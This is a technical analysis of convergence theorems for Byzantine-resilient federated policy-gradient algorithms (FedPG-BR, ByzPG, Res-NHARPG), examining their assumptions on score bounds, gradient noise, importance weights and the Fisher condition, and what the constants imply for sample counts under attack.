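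Clipping the actions can restore the bound. Ganesh and colleagues cite proofs that Gaussian policies with linear means and clipping satisfy their assumptions. *Multilinear Tensor Low-Rank Approximation for Policy-Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtains a bound by assuming bounded actions and parameters. If the action and the mean are each at most 1 in size, G is 2/ν², or 200 for ν = 0.1. If the environment clips the action only after the agent has chosen it, the score computed from the original action is still unbounded, and using the clipped action in the Gaussian formula instead biases the gradient estimate.

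With G = 200, M = 1/ν² = 100, R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the smaller formula gives L = 4 × 10⁸. This is again too pessimistic, because the proof of that formula requires only the mean squared length of the score. For a Gaussian policy, that mean is 1/ν² = 100, which reduces L to 2 × 10⁶. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) gives a bound of the same order, R/(ν²(1−γ)²), and also shows that the gradient estimate has finite variance. Both bounds grow as the exploration noise shrinks.

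The return is therefore smooth even without clipping, but the limit on individual updates no longer holds. Fan and colleagues need that limit to filter updates, and Ganesh and colleagues need it for the probability argument that replaces a factor of N − f with log N.

Neural network policies can also violate the assumption that G and M are finite. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the gradient jumps where a unit switches on. For example, if a policy's preference for one action is w·max(0, v), its derivative with respect to v is 0 for negative v and w for positive v. No finite M covers the jump at zero, and G is not finite either because w can be arbitrarily large. Fan and colleagues used a ReLU network in their CartPole experiments, so their assumption fails there. Their LunarLander and HalfCheetah networks use tanh units, which avoid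 the jumps, but the derivative with respect to v still grows with w.

| Policy | Largest score, G | Largest derivative, M |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax table | √2 | 1/2 |
| Gaussian, linear mean, no clipping | none | 1/ν² |
| Gaussian, actions and means at most 1 | 2/ν² | 1/ν² |
| ReLU network | none | none |
| Tanh network, unlimited weights | none | none |
| Tanh network, limited weights, softmax output | finite | finite |

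Limiting the weights would also change the algorithm. The theorems cover a server that adds each step to θ without restriction, and their constants must hold for every value θ reaches. The proof would have to be redone for a server that moves θ back into an allowed region after each step.

### How much honest gradients may vary

Fan and colleagues assume that every gradient estimate from a single trajectory lies within σ of the true gradient. Papers by Jordan and Fan and by Ganesh and colleagues require only that the mean squared distance be at most σ², which permits rare large errors. Jordan and Fan object that the stricter condition makes the earlier result hard to compare with theorems for training without attackers.

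However, their own assumptions also imply a strict limit on how far an estimate can be from the true gradient. If no estimate is longer than HGR/(1−γ), the limit is twice that length, or 100,000 in the pole-balancing example. The real disagreement is over how large σ must be and whether the server has to know it.

Fan and colleagues' algorithm requires the server to know σ, because it uses distances to decide which updates to accept. If every honest update is within σ of the true gradient, any two honest updates are within 2σ of each other. The server therefore treats an update as a candidate if more than half of all updates are within 2σ of it. At least one of those nearby updates must be honest, so every candidate is within 3σ of the true gradient. The server then picks the candidate nearest to the candidates' average and averages all updates within 2σ of that candidate.

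Fan and colleagues conclude that this filter keeps every honest update and accepts no update more than 3σ from the true gradient. Their proof assumes that the centre is within σ of the true gradient, but attackers can prevent this. Suppose the true gradient is 0 and σ is 1. Six honest agents send 1, one sends −1, and the three attackers send 1.1, 3 and 3. All ten updates are candidates and their average is 1.21, so the centre is the nearest candidate, the attacker's 1.1. The filter then accepts both 3s and rejects the honest −1, which is 2.1 from the centre. An earlier filter for supervised learning, which Fan and colleagues adapted, avoids the problem by using a radius of 4σ. It keeps every honest update but may accept false ones up to 7σ from the true gradient, so its guarantee has larger constants.

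Larger batches allow a smaller radius because the average of B estimates is very likely to be within a distance much smaller than σ of the true gradient. The server first tries a radius of 2σ√(V/B), where V = 2 ln(2N/δ) and δ is the accepted probability of failure. If this radius keeps fewer than (1 − α)N updates, the server returns to 2σ. Underestimating α therefore loosens the filter but does not disable it.

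The strict bound can make the filter too loose because one value of σ has to cover every policy. In the two-action problem, estimates are at most 0.25 from the true gradient at p = 0.5, but the distance approaches 1 as p approaches zero, so σ must be 1. Suppose p = 0.5 and each honest agent runs one trajectory. Four honest agents send 0.5, three send 0, and the three attackers send −1.5. All ten updates pass the filter, which has a radius of 2, and the server averages them to −0.25, a step in the wrong direction. With 100 trajectories per agent and the largest δ that the theorem allows, the radius is still about 0.96, although the honest updates have a standard deviation of only 0.025.

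A smaller σ can exclude the most useful updates. At p = 0.001, the standard deviation of a single estimate is about 0.03. If the server sets σ to that value, the filter's radius is about 0.06. An honest agent that tries the rewarded action sends 0.999, and the filter rejects it.

In practice, Fan and colleagues let the server estimate σ. For CartPole they set it to 0.06, whereas the score bound, with G = 1 and their γ of 0.999, gives a strict limit of a million. They also set δ to 0.6, but their theorem requires it to be at most 1/(5NB), or about 0.001 for ten agents with 16 trajectories each. The theorem therefore does not cover the settings that produced the good results in these experiments.

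Rules such as the trimmed mean respond to the spread of the updates they receive. They do not take σ as an input, and σ appears only in the analysis, which is why a bound on the variance is enough for Jordan and Fan. Ganesh and colleagues also use the strict limit that follows from the score bound, but only in their proof, so their server never needs its value.

### Importance weights

In Fan and colleagues' algorithm, the server combines the agents' updates and then takes several more steps using trajectories it samples itself. To correct the combined gradient as the policy changes, it gives each new trajectory an importance weight, which is its probability under the old policy divided by its probability under the current one. The proof assumes that the variance of these weights stays below a constant W.

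Each weight is a product of one ratio per action, so a small change in the policy can have a large effect on the weights of long trajectories. Suppose a policy makes 500 independent choices between two actions, each with probability 0.5. If the probability of one action falls to 0.45, the variance of the weights is about 150, and if it falls to 0.40, about 700 million.

No finite W bounds the variance for all policies, even in the one-step problem. If the old policy chose the rewarded action half the time and the new one chooses it with probability p, the variance is roughly 1/(4p) for small p and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Jordan and Fan assume instead that the variance is at most W times the squared distance between the two parameter vectors. No finite W satisfies this assumption in the same example either, because the distance grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. W would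 have to be at least 5 for p = 0.001 and at least 1,300 for p = 0.000001.

One could require the bound only for the policies that occur in training, but these are unknown in advance and depend partly on the attackers. But Fan and colleagues' theorem requires W beforehand to set the step size. Even with W = 0, the largest step size it allows in the pole-balancing example is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ for batches of 16.

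Measuring the variance during training is also unreliable. At p = 0.001, the true variance is about 249, almost all of it from the one trajectory in a thousand that has a weight of 500. A server that samples 100 trajectories will probably draw none of these, so all its weights will be about 0.5 and it will measure a variance of zero. These difficulties support Ganesh and colleagues' objection to the assumption.

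One algorithm uses second derivatives to estimate how the gradient changes between the old and new parameters. Each agent picks a random point on the line between them and runs the policy with the parameters at that point. It then estimates the second derivative of the return and multiplies it by the change in parameters. On average, this product equals the change in the gradient. The trajectories don't need to be reweighted because each comes from the policy being evaluated. Agents sample two trajectories per round instead of one, but they can compute the product without storing a full matrix of second derivatives.

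This method depends more heavily on smooth policies. Automatic differentiation, the standard way to compute the derivatives the method needs, misses the jump in slope where a ReLU unit switches on. For a ReLU network, the estimated change in the gradient can therefore be wrong even on average.

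## When does a defended policy gradient method reach a stationary point?

FedPG-BR and ByzPG, two algorithms that use a central server, provably reach an ε-stationary point if fewer than half of the agents are Byzantine. In both theorems, the error that attackers cause shrinks as the agents' batches grow, but not as training continues. The batch size therefore has to be large enough for the desired accuracy.

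### How FedPG-BR works

In each round of Fan and colleagues' algorithm, the server sends out its parameters θ₀, and each honest agent returns an update averaged over B trajectories. The server then applies the distance filter from the previous section with a radius of 2σ√(V/B), where V = 2 ln(2N/δ). If too few updates pass, it uses a radius of 2σ instead. It averages the updates that pass to get μ, its estimate of the gradient at θ₀.

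The server does not use μ for a single large step. It takes many small steps and corrects μ as the policy changes. Before each step, it samples b trajectories with its current parameters θₙ and moves in the direction

v = μ + average of [g(τ|θₙ) − ω(τ)·g(τ|θ₀)]

Here g(τ|θ) is the gradient estimate from trajectory τ, and ω(τ) is the trajectory's importance weight. On average, the expression in brackets equals the change in the true gradient since the start of the round.

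In the two-action problem, suppose the round starts at p = 0.5 with μ = 0.25, the exact gradient, and the server has since raised p to 0.562. The server samples one trajectory. If it contains action A, the gradient estimates are 0.438 at the new policy and 0.5 at the old one, the importance weight is 0.889, and v is 0.243. If it contains action B, the reward is zero and v stays at 0.25. The expected value of v is 0.246, the true gradient at the new policy. An ordinary estimate from the same trajectory would be either 0.438 or 0, so its standard deviation is about 64 times larger.

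The correction removes sampling noise but not the attackers' influence. If false updates shift μ by −0.1, they also shift every step in the round by −0.1.

The server draws the number of steps from a geometric distribution with mean B/b, so it samples about B trajectories per round, as many as each agent. To do this, it needs its own copy of the environment, which in the hospital example means the coordinator would need its own patients.

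### How far a surviving false update can be from the truth

Fan and colleagues claim that the filter keeps every honest update and accepts nothing more than 3σ from the true gradient. Both claims follow if the update at the filter's centre is within σ of the true gradient. Every honest update is then within 2σ of the centre and passes, and any false update that passes is also within 2σ of the centre, so it is within 3σ of the true gradient. The same argument works for the smaller radius, with σ√(V/B) in place of σ, and holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

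The weak point in the proof is the location of the centre, as the previous section's example showed. The proof shows that the candidates' average is within (1 + 2α)σ of the true gradient, but the candidate nearest to that average may be up to 3σ from the true gradient.

Doubling the radius around the centre, as in the earlier filter for supervised learning, repairs the argument but raises the distance limit from 3σ to 7σ. The corruption term scales with the square of this limit, so it becomes about 5.4 times larger, but it still depends on α and B in the same way.

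The rule for choosing candidates comes from *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018). In that paper, the server averages each agent's gradients over all rounds so far and permanently excludes agents whose averages deviate too much. This averaging means each agent needs to compute only one gradient per round. Alistarh and colleagues prove their result only for convex functions. FedPG-BR compares updates within a single round, so it can handle a changing set of attackers but needs a large batch every round.

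### The theorem

The theorem bounds E‖∇J‖² for a policy that the server picks at random from the T rounds, so it describes an average round and not necessarily the last one. The bound is the sum of

- 2Ψ(J* − J₀)/(T·B^(1/3)), the optimisation term,
- 8σ²/((1 − α)²·N·B), the sampling term, and
- 96α²σ²V/((1 − α)²·B), the corruption term.

J* − J₀ is the optimality gap at the start of training. The constant Ψ grows with the smoothness constant L and with W, the bound on the variance of the importance weights.

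The theorem sets b = 1 and allows a step size of at most 1/(2ΨB^(2/3)). It also requires V ≤ B, so that the filter's first radius is no larger than its second. It requires δ ≤ 1/(5NB) as well, so that the first filter fails too rarely to add much to the error. With ten agents, the conditions on V and δ together require at least 20 trajectories per agent per round.

The importance weights also impose a minimum on B, the number of trajectories each agent samples per round. For long trajectories, the theorem requires B to be at least about 8(W + 1), regardless of the rewards or discount factor. If W is 150, roughly the smaller variance in the previous section's example of 500 choices, each agent needs at least 1,200 trajectories per round.

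The constants make the corruption term large even in the two-action problem, where σ = 1. With ten agents, three attackers and 10,000 trajectories per agent, V is about 32. The sampling term is then 0.0002 and the corruption term 0.057. The squared gradient in this problem never exceeds 0.0625, so the theorem adds hardly any information. Training for longer does not help, because the optimisation term is already small. If the policy starts at p = 0.5 and W is 1, this term is about 0.08/T, which is below 0.01 after ten rounds.

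The true constants are even larger than those in the printed theorem. Fan and colleagues say in a note to their proof that a correction adds a constant factor to the bound, and their corrected derivation multiplies the whole right-hand side by four. With this factor, each agent in the example needs about 40,000 trajectories per round before the corruption term falls below 0.0625.

### Why the proof works

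The proof starts with the error in μ, written e. The server averages at least (1 − α)N updates, and at most αN of them are false. If each false update is within 3σ√(V/B) of the true gradient, together they can shift the average by at most

α/(1 − α) · 3σ√(V/B)

Squaring this gives 9α²σ²V/((1 − α)²B). Fan and colleagues' bound has 48 in place of 9 because it also covers the honest agents' noise and the rounds in which the first filter fails. The honest updates contribute an error of order σ²/(N·B), since their noise is independent and partly cancels.

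Each small step then raises the expected return by about η‖∇J‖², minus losses from e and from the noise in the correction. This noise grows with the distance between θₙ and θ₀. The limit on the step size keeps the policy close enough to θ₀ that the gain outweighs the loss from noise during a typical round of B steps.

Because the number of steps in a round follows a geometric distribution, the expected gain from taking one more step is exactly 1/B of the expected gain over the round. The total gain over all rounds is at most J* − J₀. Dividing this bound by T, B and the step size η gives the optimisation term, whose unusual power of B comes from the factor 1/(ηB) = 2Ψ/B^(1/3).

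The attackers can send new false updates in every round, so the error e contributes to the bound each time, and averaging over T rounds leaves its contribution unchanged. A larger batch reduces this contribution, but slightly less than proportionally, because V grows slowly with the batch size.

### How many trajectories each agent needs

To reach an ε-stationary point, every term has to be of order ε². This requires a batch of order (1/N + α²)/ε² and a number of rounds of order 1/(ε²B^(1/3)). Multiplying the two gives B^(2/3)/ε² trajectories per agent, which is at most of order

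(N^(−2/3) + α^(4/3)) / ε^(10/3)

Fan and colleagues write this bound with ε^(5/3). In the notation used here, halving ε means training needs about ten times as many samples.

With ten agents, three of them attackers, N^(−2/3) is 0.215 and α^(4/3) is 0.201, so each agent needs about 42% as many trajectories as it would alone, ignoring constants. If the federation grows but three in ten agents are still attackers, this percentage falls toward 20% but no lower.

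Including the constants reverses the conclusion for ten agents. For a lone agent without attackers, the sampling term is 8σ²/B. For ten agents with three attackers and V = 32, the sampling and corruption terms total about 566σ²/B. To reach the same accuracy as the lone agent, the ten agents need a batch about 71 times as large and, because the number of trajectories grows as B^(2/3), about 17 times as many trajectories per agent. Even with an unlimited number of agents, the theorem guarantees a saving only if fewer than about 5 per cent are attackers.

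Joining such a federation is not necessarily harmful, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the error. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, ten agents including three attackers learned faster than one agent alone, although the theorem does not guarantee this.

### How ByzPG works

Jordan and Fan replace the loop of server steps with a random choice in each round. With probability q, all agents sample large batches of B trajectories, and the server combines their updates with a robust aggregation rule. Otherwise, only the server samples, using a small batch of b trajectories to correct its previous gradient estimate:

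v_t = v_(t−1) + average of [g(τ|θ_t) − ω(τ)·g(τ|θ_(t−1))]

The first round always uses large batches. This gradient estimator comes from PAGE, a general optimisation method, and Jordan and Fan build on PAGE-PG, its version for single-agent reinforcement learning. FedPG-BR compares the current policy with the one at the start of the round, whereas ByzPG compares it with the policy one step earlier. Consecutive policies are usually closer together, so ByzPG's importance weights vary less, but errors in its correction accumulate until the next large batch.

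Jordan and Fan keep the agents out of the small-batch rounds. Byz-VR-Marina, an earlier method for supervised learning, collects updates from all agents in every round. According to Jordan and Fan's analysis, the bias from attackers would outweigh the reduction in noise if their method did the same here.

ByzPG replaces FedPG-BR's strict limit on gradient noise with a bound on the noise's variance, and keeps the bounds on the score function and its derivative. It also assumes that the variance of the importance weights is at most a constant times the squared distance between the two parameter vectors. This is no stronger than FedPG-BR's assumption that the variance stays below a fixed limit W, because the FedPG-BR proof derives the same inequality from W, with the constant H(2HG² + M)(W + 1).

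### What the ByzPG theorem guarantees

The robust rule must keep its expected squared error below Cα times the average squared distance between two honest updates, for some constant C. Jordan and Fan suggest the geometric median combined with bucketing, which meets this condition for any attacker fraction below one half. For a policy from a random round, the theorem then gives

E‖∇J‖² ≤ 2Φ₀/(ηT) + (C′σ²/B)·(α + 1/N)

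where C′ is another constant, and Φ₀ is the starting optimality gap plus η/q times the squared error of the first gradient estimate. The corruption term is C′ασ²/B. As with FedPG-BR, it shrinks with the batch size but not with the number of rounds.

ByzPG's corruption term is proportional to α, whereas FedPG-BR's is proportional to α², because ByzPG makes a weaker assumption about noise. Suppose each honest update equals x with probability α and 0 otherwise, so its variance is about αx². In an environment where honest updates are always 0, attackers can send x at the same rate, which shifts the average by αx. The squared shift is α²x², or about α times the variance. FedPG-BR's assumption limits x itself, so the squared shift is at most α² times a constant.

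The constants also depend on α when attackers are close to a majority. Suppose 50 of 101 agents send 0, 50 send 1 and one sends 0.5. The honest agents may be the one that sent 0.5 together with either the 50 that sent 0 or the 50 that sent 1. Their average is about 0.01 or 0.99, so any output is at least 0.49 away from one of the two possible averages. The average squared distance between honest updates is only about 0.01 either way, so C must be at least about 50. C grows without limit as the number of agents increases and attackers remain just short of a majority.

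The proof tracks the optimality gap plus η/q times the squared error of the current gradient estimate. An error from a poisoned large batch affects every step until the next large batch, on average 1/q rounds later, and the factor η/q accounts for this. In each round, the tracked sum falls on average by at least (η/2)‖∇J‖² minus a term proportional to the error of a fresh large batch. Summing this bound over all rounds gives the theorem.

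Jordan and Fan then set q = 1/B, so an agent samples one trajectory per round on average, however large B is. From the theorem, they conclude that each agent needs a number of trajectories of order

(√α/√N + 1/N) / ε³

This is linear speedup when there are no attackers. If a fixed fraction of the agents are attackers, the number of samples each agent needs still falls as 1/√N, whereas for FedPG-BR it levels off as N grows.

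### Whether ByzPG speeds up as much as claimed

The improvement with the number of agents, N, depends on a step in the proof that does not follow from the algorithm. In small-batch rounds, only the server samples, so the variance of its correction depends on b and not on N, but Jordan and Fan divide this variance by N. For the details, they refer to their proof for the version without a server, in which every agent samples in every round.

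Without this division, the algorithm needs smaller steps and more rounds. The number of trajectories per agent is then of order

(√α + 1/√N) / ε³

For ten honest agents, the saving falls from a factor of ten to about three. The server could restore the missing factor by sampling N times as many trajectories in each small batch. But with ten agents and three attackers, it would then sample about twice as many trajectories as a single agent needs.

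The table compares the requirements per agent, ignoring constants. Each figure is a multiple of what one agent would need alone with the same algorithm.

| | FedPG-BR | ByzPG, as published | ByzPG, without the division by N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the cost | (N^(−2/3) + α^(4/3))/ε^(10/3) | (√α/√N + 1/N)/ε³ | (√α + 1/√N)/ε³ |
| 10 agents, no attackers | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 10 agents, 3 attackers | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
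| 1,000 agents, 300 attackers | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

The figure of 0.02 also assumes that the step size can keep growing with √N. The theorem limits the step size to order 1/L, so the number of rounds cannot fall below order L/ε², however many agents join.

Even without the disputed factor, ByzPG needs fewer trajectories than FedPG-BR at high accuracy. For ε = 0.01, a lone agent needs about 4.6 times as many trajectories with FedPG-BR as with ByzPG, again ignoring constants. With ten agents and three attackers, ByzPG still needs less than half as many as FedPG-BR. Doubling the batch size B roughly halves the corruption term in both algorithms, but it increases the total number of trajectories by about 59 per cent in FedPG-BR and 41 per cent in ByzPG.

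### Results from 2025 and 2026

The strict assumption about noise still appears in newer work. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a convergence theorem for SecApp, a robust aggregation method. The theorem again requires every single-trajectory estimate to be within σ of the true gradient, for every policy, and uses the same bounds G and M on the policy's derivatives. The paper calls the condition on σ "bounded variance", but it is the stricter condition that Jordan and Fan avoid. The previous section's objections to these assumptions also apply to SecApp.

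Other recent theorems cover more general kinds of training but give no guarantees under attack. *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) analyses agents whose environments differ. Its two algorithms, S-FedPG and RS-FedPG, are forms of federated averaging, so a single attacker can steer the result. *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training* (2026) studies a federated actor-critic method, in which agents also learn a value estimate and use it to improve the policy updates. The error bound in its proof has terms for the starting error and the step size, but no corruption term.

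*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers actor-critic training under attack, but its attackers corrupt the communication links between agents, not the agents themselves. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) proves convergence to the optimal value functions under the same kind of attack. Like Maity and Mitra's result, this one applies to agents that learn values instead of following a policy gradient.

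## When does it provably reach a near-optimal policy?

The theorems for FedPG-BR and ByzPG guarantee convergence only to a stationary point, where the policy may still be poor. Ganesh and colleagues prove that the expected return of their algorithm, Res-NHARPG, approaches the best possible return, up to a fixed error, as long as fewer than half of the agents are Byzantine. Their proof adds the assumptions that every change in the parameters changes the policy's behaviour by a minimum amount, and that the policy class is rich enough to represent a good policy. Tabular softmax policies and ordinary neural networks violate the first of these assumptions.

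### From a small gradient to a small optimality gap

The advantage A(s, a) is the extra return an agent expects from taking action a in state s and then following its policy, compared with following its policy from the start. The optimality gap is the average advantage of the best policy's actions, divided by 1−γ:

J* − J(θ) = E*[A(s, a)]/(1−γ)

Here E* is the average over the states and actions that the best policy visits, with later steps discounted.

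The proof connects the advantages to the gradient through the score function, written ψ(s, a). The Fisher information matrix F(θ) is the average of ψψᵀ over the states and actions that the current policy visits. It measures how strongly the policy's behaviour responds to a parameter change in each direction. With u = F(θ)⁻¹∇J(θ), the product (1−γ)u·ψ is the best approximation of the advantage by a linear function of the score. The two assumptions concern this approximation:

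- Fisher non-degeneracy requires the smallest eigenvalue of F(θ) to be at least a constant μ_F > 0 for every θ. The length of u is then at most ‖∇J‖/μ_F.
- The compatible function approximation error is the mean squared error of the approximation, averaged over the best policy's states and actions. It must be at most ε_bias for every θ.

Splitting the advantage into the approximation and its error gives

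J* − J(θ) ≤ √ε_bias/(1−γ) + (G/μ_F)·‖∇J(θ)‖

This inequality comes from *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* (2021). At a stationary point, only the first term remains, so no stationary point can be much worse than the best policy.

The first term can still be large. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum return is 100. A typical error of 0.01 in the advantages then adds 1 to the bound, and a typical error of 1 adds 100, which makes the bound uninformative.

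### Which policies satisfy the assumptions

The Gaussian policy with a linear mean from the assumptions section has F(θ) = E[φφᵀ]/ν², where φ is the feature vector and ν is the standard deviation of the noise. The policy satisfies the Fisher condition if the features are linearly independent and every policy visits enough different states. But its score is unbounded, which violates another assumption. Using logistic noise of scale s instead bounds the score. With features of length at most 1, the score is at most 1/s, its derivative is at most 1/(2s²), and F(θ) = E[φφᵀ]/(3s²).

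Such policies usually have a positive ε_bias. Suppose an action a earns −a², so the best action is 0, and the policy draws a from a Gaussian with mean θ and standard deviation 0.1. At θ = 0, the gradient is zero and the gap is 0.01, due entirely to exploration noise. At θ = 1, the linear approximation's estimate of the best action's advantage is off by 0.99. Since ε_bias must account for every θ, the fixed error in the bound is at least 0.99, even though training can reduce the gap to 0.01.

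Cesani, Papini and Restelli (2026) argue in *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* that an error averaged over the best policy's visits can't be checked, because that policy is unknown. They average over the current policy's visits instead, so their bound multiplies √ε_bias by the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of the best policy's visit frequency to the current policy's. In the first section's chain of 20 correct choices, this ratio is about a million for the untrained policy.

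Softmax tables have zero ε_bias, as Ganesh and colleagues note, but they never satisfy the Fisher condition. Adding the same number to all of a state's parameters leaves every probability unchanged, so F(θ) has a zero eigenvalue. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) proves this and shows that the other eigenvalues approach zero as the policy becomes deterministic, so ignoring the zero eigenvalues does not help. In the one-parameter version of the two-action problem, F(θ) is p(1−p), which is about 0.001 at both p = 0.001 and p = 0.999.

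No other parametrisation of the two-action problem satisfies the theorem's assumptions. With one parameter, the scores are p′/p and −p′/(1−p), where p′ is the derivative of p, and F(θ) is p′²/(p(1−p)). If the scores are at most G in size and F(θ) is at least μ_F, then p must stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. |p′| must therefore stay above some minimum for every θ, so p would eventually leave the range from 0 to 1. Extra parameters do not help because both scores are multiples of ∇p, so F(θ) is zero in every direction perpendicular to ∇p.

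*On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* counts some neural softmax policies as satisfying the Fisher condition. Its argument shows that F(θ) is positive definite at each θ, but the bound needs a single μ_F that holds for all θ. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* finds that neural softmax policies also have no such constant as they approach determinism. Ganesh and colleagues extend the single-agent algorithm from *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods* (Fatkhullin, Barakat and colleagues, 2023), which warns that its results may not hold for softmax policies for this reason.

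Overparametrised networks violate the Fisher condition even with continuous actions. Redundant parameters give the Fisher matrix zero eigenvalues, as *Ultimate limit on learning non-Markovian behavior* (2023) explains for statistical models in general. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Any standard network with a hidden layer also violates the condition where all outgoing weights of that layer are zero, because the incoming weights then have no effect. A larger network may reduce ε_bias, but it still does not satisfy the Fisher condition.

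Restricting the parameters to a region where F(θ) is well behaved would require a different proof. Cesani and colleagues point out that the server would have to project each step back into the region, which can remove part of the gradient. For tabular softmax policies, *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* avoids the Fisher condition, but only for training without attackers.

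### How Res-NHARPG works

The name stands for Resilient Normalized Hessian-Aided Recursive Policy Gradient. In round t, the server sends out θ_t, and each honest agent does the following:

1. It samples a trajectory with θ_t and computes an ordinary gradient estimate g.
2. It computes v, the estimate of the gradient's change described earlier, from a second trajectory. This uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the return, at a random point between θ_(t−1) and θ_t.
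3. It updates its running estimate to dᵢ ← (1 − 1/t)(dᵢ + v) + g/t and sends dᵢ to the server.

The server uses an (f, λ)-resilient rule to combine the estimates into a vector d. It then moves the parameters by γ_t·d/‖d‖, where the step length γ_t is 6G/(μ_F(t + 2)).

In the two-action problem, suppose θ moves from 0 to 0.25, so the true gradient falls from 0.25 to about 0.246. If the random point is the midpoint, v is −0.0073 when the second trajectory contains action A and 0 when it contains B. On average, v is about −0.0039, which matches the true change in the gradient. Without v, the running estimate would lag behind the current policy, as it does with ordinary momentum.

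Because the server normalises d, attackers can change the direction of a step but not its length. With G = 1 and μ_F = 0.01, the first step has length 200 and the step in round 1,000 has length 0.6. Ganesh and colleagues leave to future work a version that does not need such constants.

Methods that use second derivatives (the Hessian) may perform worse in practice than their guarantees imply. Fatkhullin and colleagues tuned several single-agent methods on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, and their Hessian-based methods did consistently worse than a simpler one with a weaker guarantee. They suspect that the Hessian estimates are noisier than the gradient estimates.

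Cesani and colleagues reach the same dependence on ε without a Hessian. Their agent draws each trajectory from either the current or the previous policy with equal probability, which keeps the importance weights at most 2. Their theorem covers one agent and no attackers, but Ganesh and colleagues' proof requires only that the corrections be right on average and at most proportional to how far the policy last moved. Cesani and colleagues' corrections meet both requirements for trajectories of fixed length, so the defence should extend to them.

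### The theorem

After T rounds, the expected optimality gap of the last policy is at most

√ε_bias/(1−γ) + O( √(log T/(N·T)) + λ·√((log N + log T)/T) )

This theorem covers the final policy, whereas the theorems for FedPG-BR and ByzPG cover a policy from a random round. It also doesn't require the server to sample its own trajectories. The corruption term, which contains λ, shrinks as training continues, so the agents do not need large batches.

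To bring the gap within ε of the fixed error, each agent needs a number of trajectories of order

(1/N + λ² log N)·log(1/ε)/ε²

The Fisher condition would also turn the earlier theorems into near-optimality results, because a gradient of size ε then implies a gap of at most Gε/μ_F plus the fixed error. ByzPG would then need on the order of 1/ε³ trajectories, which is 100 times as many as 1/ε² when ε = 0.01. Res-NHARPG needs fewer because its proof uses the link between gradient and gap in every round rather than only at the end. Cesani and colleagues show that even a single agent without attackers needs at least on the order of 1/ε² trajectories in the worst case.

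### Why the proof works

A normalised step of length γ_t raises the return by at least γ_t(‖∇J‖ − 8‖e‖)/3 − Lγ_t²/2, where e is the difference between the server's estimate d and the true gradient. The Fisher condition ensures that ‖∇J‖ is at least μ_F/G times the gap to the optimal return, apart from the fixed error. With the chosen step length, each round therefore removes a fraction 2/(t + 2) of the gap and adds an error proportional to γ_t‖e‖. The gap falls as 1/√t if ‖e‖ falls at that rate.

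The rest of the proof bounds e, which Ganesh and colleagues split into two parts. The first is the distance from the average of the honest estimates to the true gradient. The honest agents' noise is independent, so this part is of order √(log t/((N − f)t)). The second is the distance from the server's aggregate to that honest average. By the definition of λ, this distance is at most λ times the honest spread, and so at most 2λ times the largest error of any honest agent.

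Each honest agent's error is exactly an average of t terms,

dᵢ − ∇J = (M₁ + … + M_t)/t

Each term M_j combines the noise of one gradient estimate with j − 1 times the noise of one correction v. The correction's noise is proportional to the step length, which shrinks as 1/j, so every M_j stays below a constant C₁. Each term also has mean zero given the earlier rounds, so the terms form a martingale difference sequence.

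The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality implies that the probability of such an average being more than x from zero is less than 2e²·exp(−t·x²/(2C₁²)). This probability falls so fast as x grows that the largest of N − f errors is only slightly larger than a typical one. Farhadkhani and colleagues instead bounded the largest squared error by the sum of all of them, which makes the bound larger by a factor of N − f. For 70 honest agents, the new argument replaces a factor of 70 with log 70, about 4.2, ignoring a logarithm of t.

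The constants remain large. The final bound multiplies C₁ by 32G/μ_F, and C₁ contains 6G/μ_F times the smoothness constant L, so the corruption term is proportional to 1/μ_F² and the number of trajectories to 1/μ_F⁴. The published sample count has only 1/μ_F² because it drops a factor from C₁. The eigenvalues of F(θ) add up to at most G², so μ_F is at most G²/d for a policy with d parameters. Since L also grows with G², the corruption term grows at least as fast as d², and the number of trajectories the guarantee requires grows at least as fast as d⁴. For a policy with 100 parameters, d⁴ is 100 million. The honest part of the bound has the same dependence once the squared step length is written out correctly, so a single agent's guarantee worsens with d at the same rate.

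### Thirty attackers among 100 agents

Ganesh and colleagues call the sample count order-optimal when λ is of order f/N, because it then matches a lower bound for a related optimisation problem, up to logarithmic factors. That bound is proportional to 1/N + f²/N². With 100 agents (N), 30 of them attackers (f), the sum is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each agent then needs a tenth of the trajectories it would need alone, as it would in a group of ten honest agents.

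The table gives λ for the six rules. The only new one is mean around median, which averages the N − f values closest to the median in each coordinate. The factor Δ is the smaller of √d and 2√(N − f). The table's values assume a policy with at least 280 parameters, for which Δ² = 280. A lone agent corresponds to a value of 1.

| Rule | λ | λ² with 30 attackers among 100 | Called order-optimal | Computation |
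|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 2f/(N − f) | 0.73 | yes | NP-hard |
| Trimmed mean | Δ·f/(N − f) | 51 | yes | d·N |
| Mean around median | 2Δ·f/(N − f) | 206 | yes | d·N |
| Coordinate-wise median | Δ·N/(2(N − f)) | 143 | no | d·N |
| Krum* | 1 + √((N − f)/(N − 2f)) | 5.4 | no | d·N² |
| Geometric median | 1 + (N − f)/√(N(N − 2f)) | 4.4 | no | d·N, times logarithms |

Minimum-diameter averaging comes closest to the promised saving, but its λ² is 0.73, not 0.09. Adding 1/N gives 0.74, and multiplying by the log N factor in the published sample count gives about 3.4. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that joining the group saves any trajectories at this attacker fraction. Computing the average is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. A direct search would compare about 3 × 10²⁵ groups in every round.

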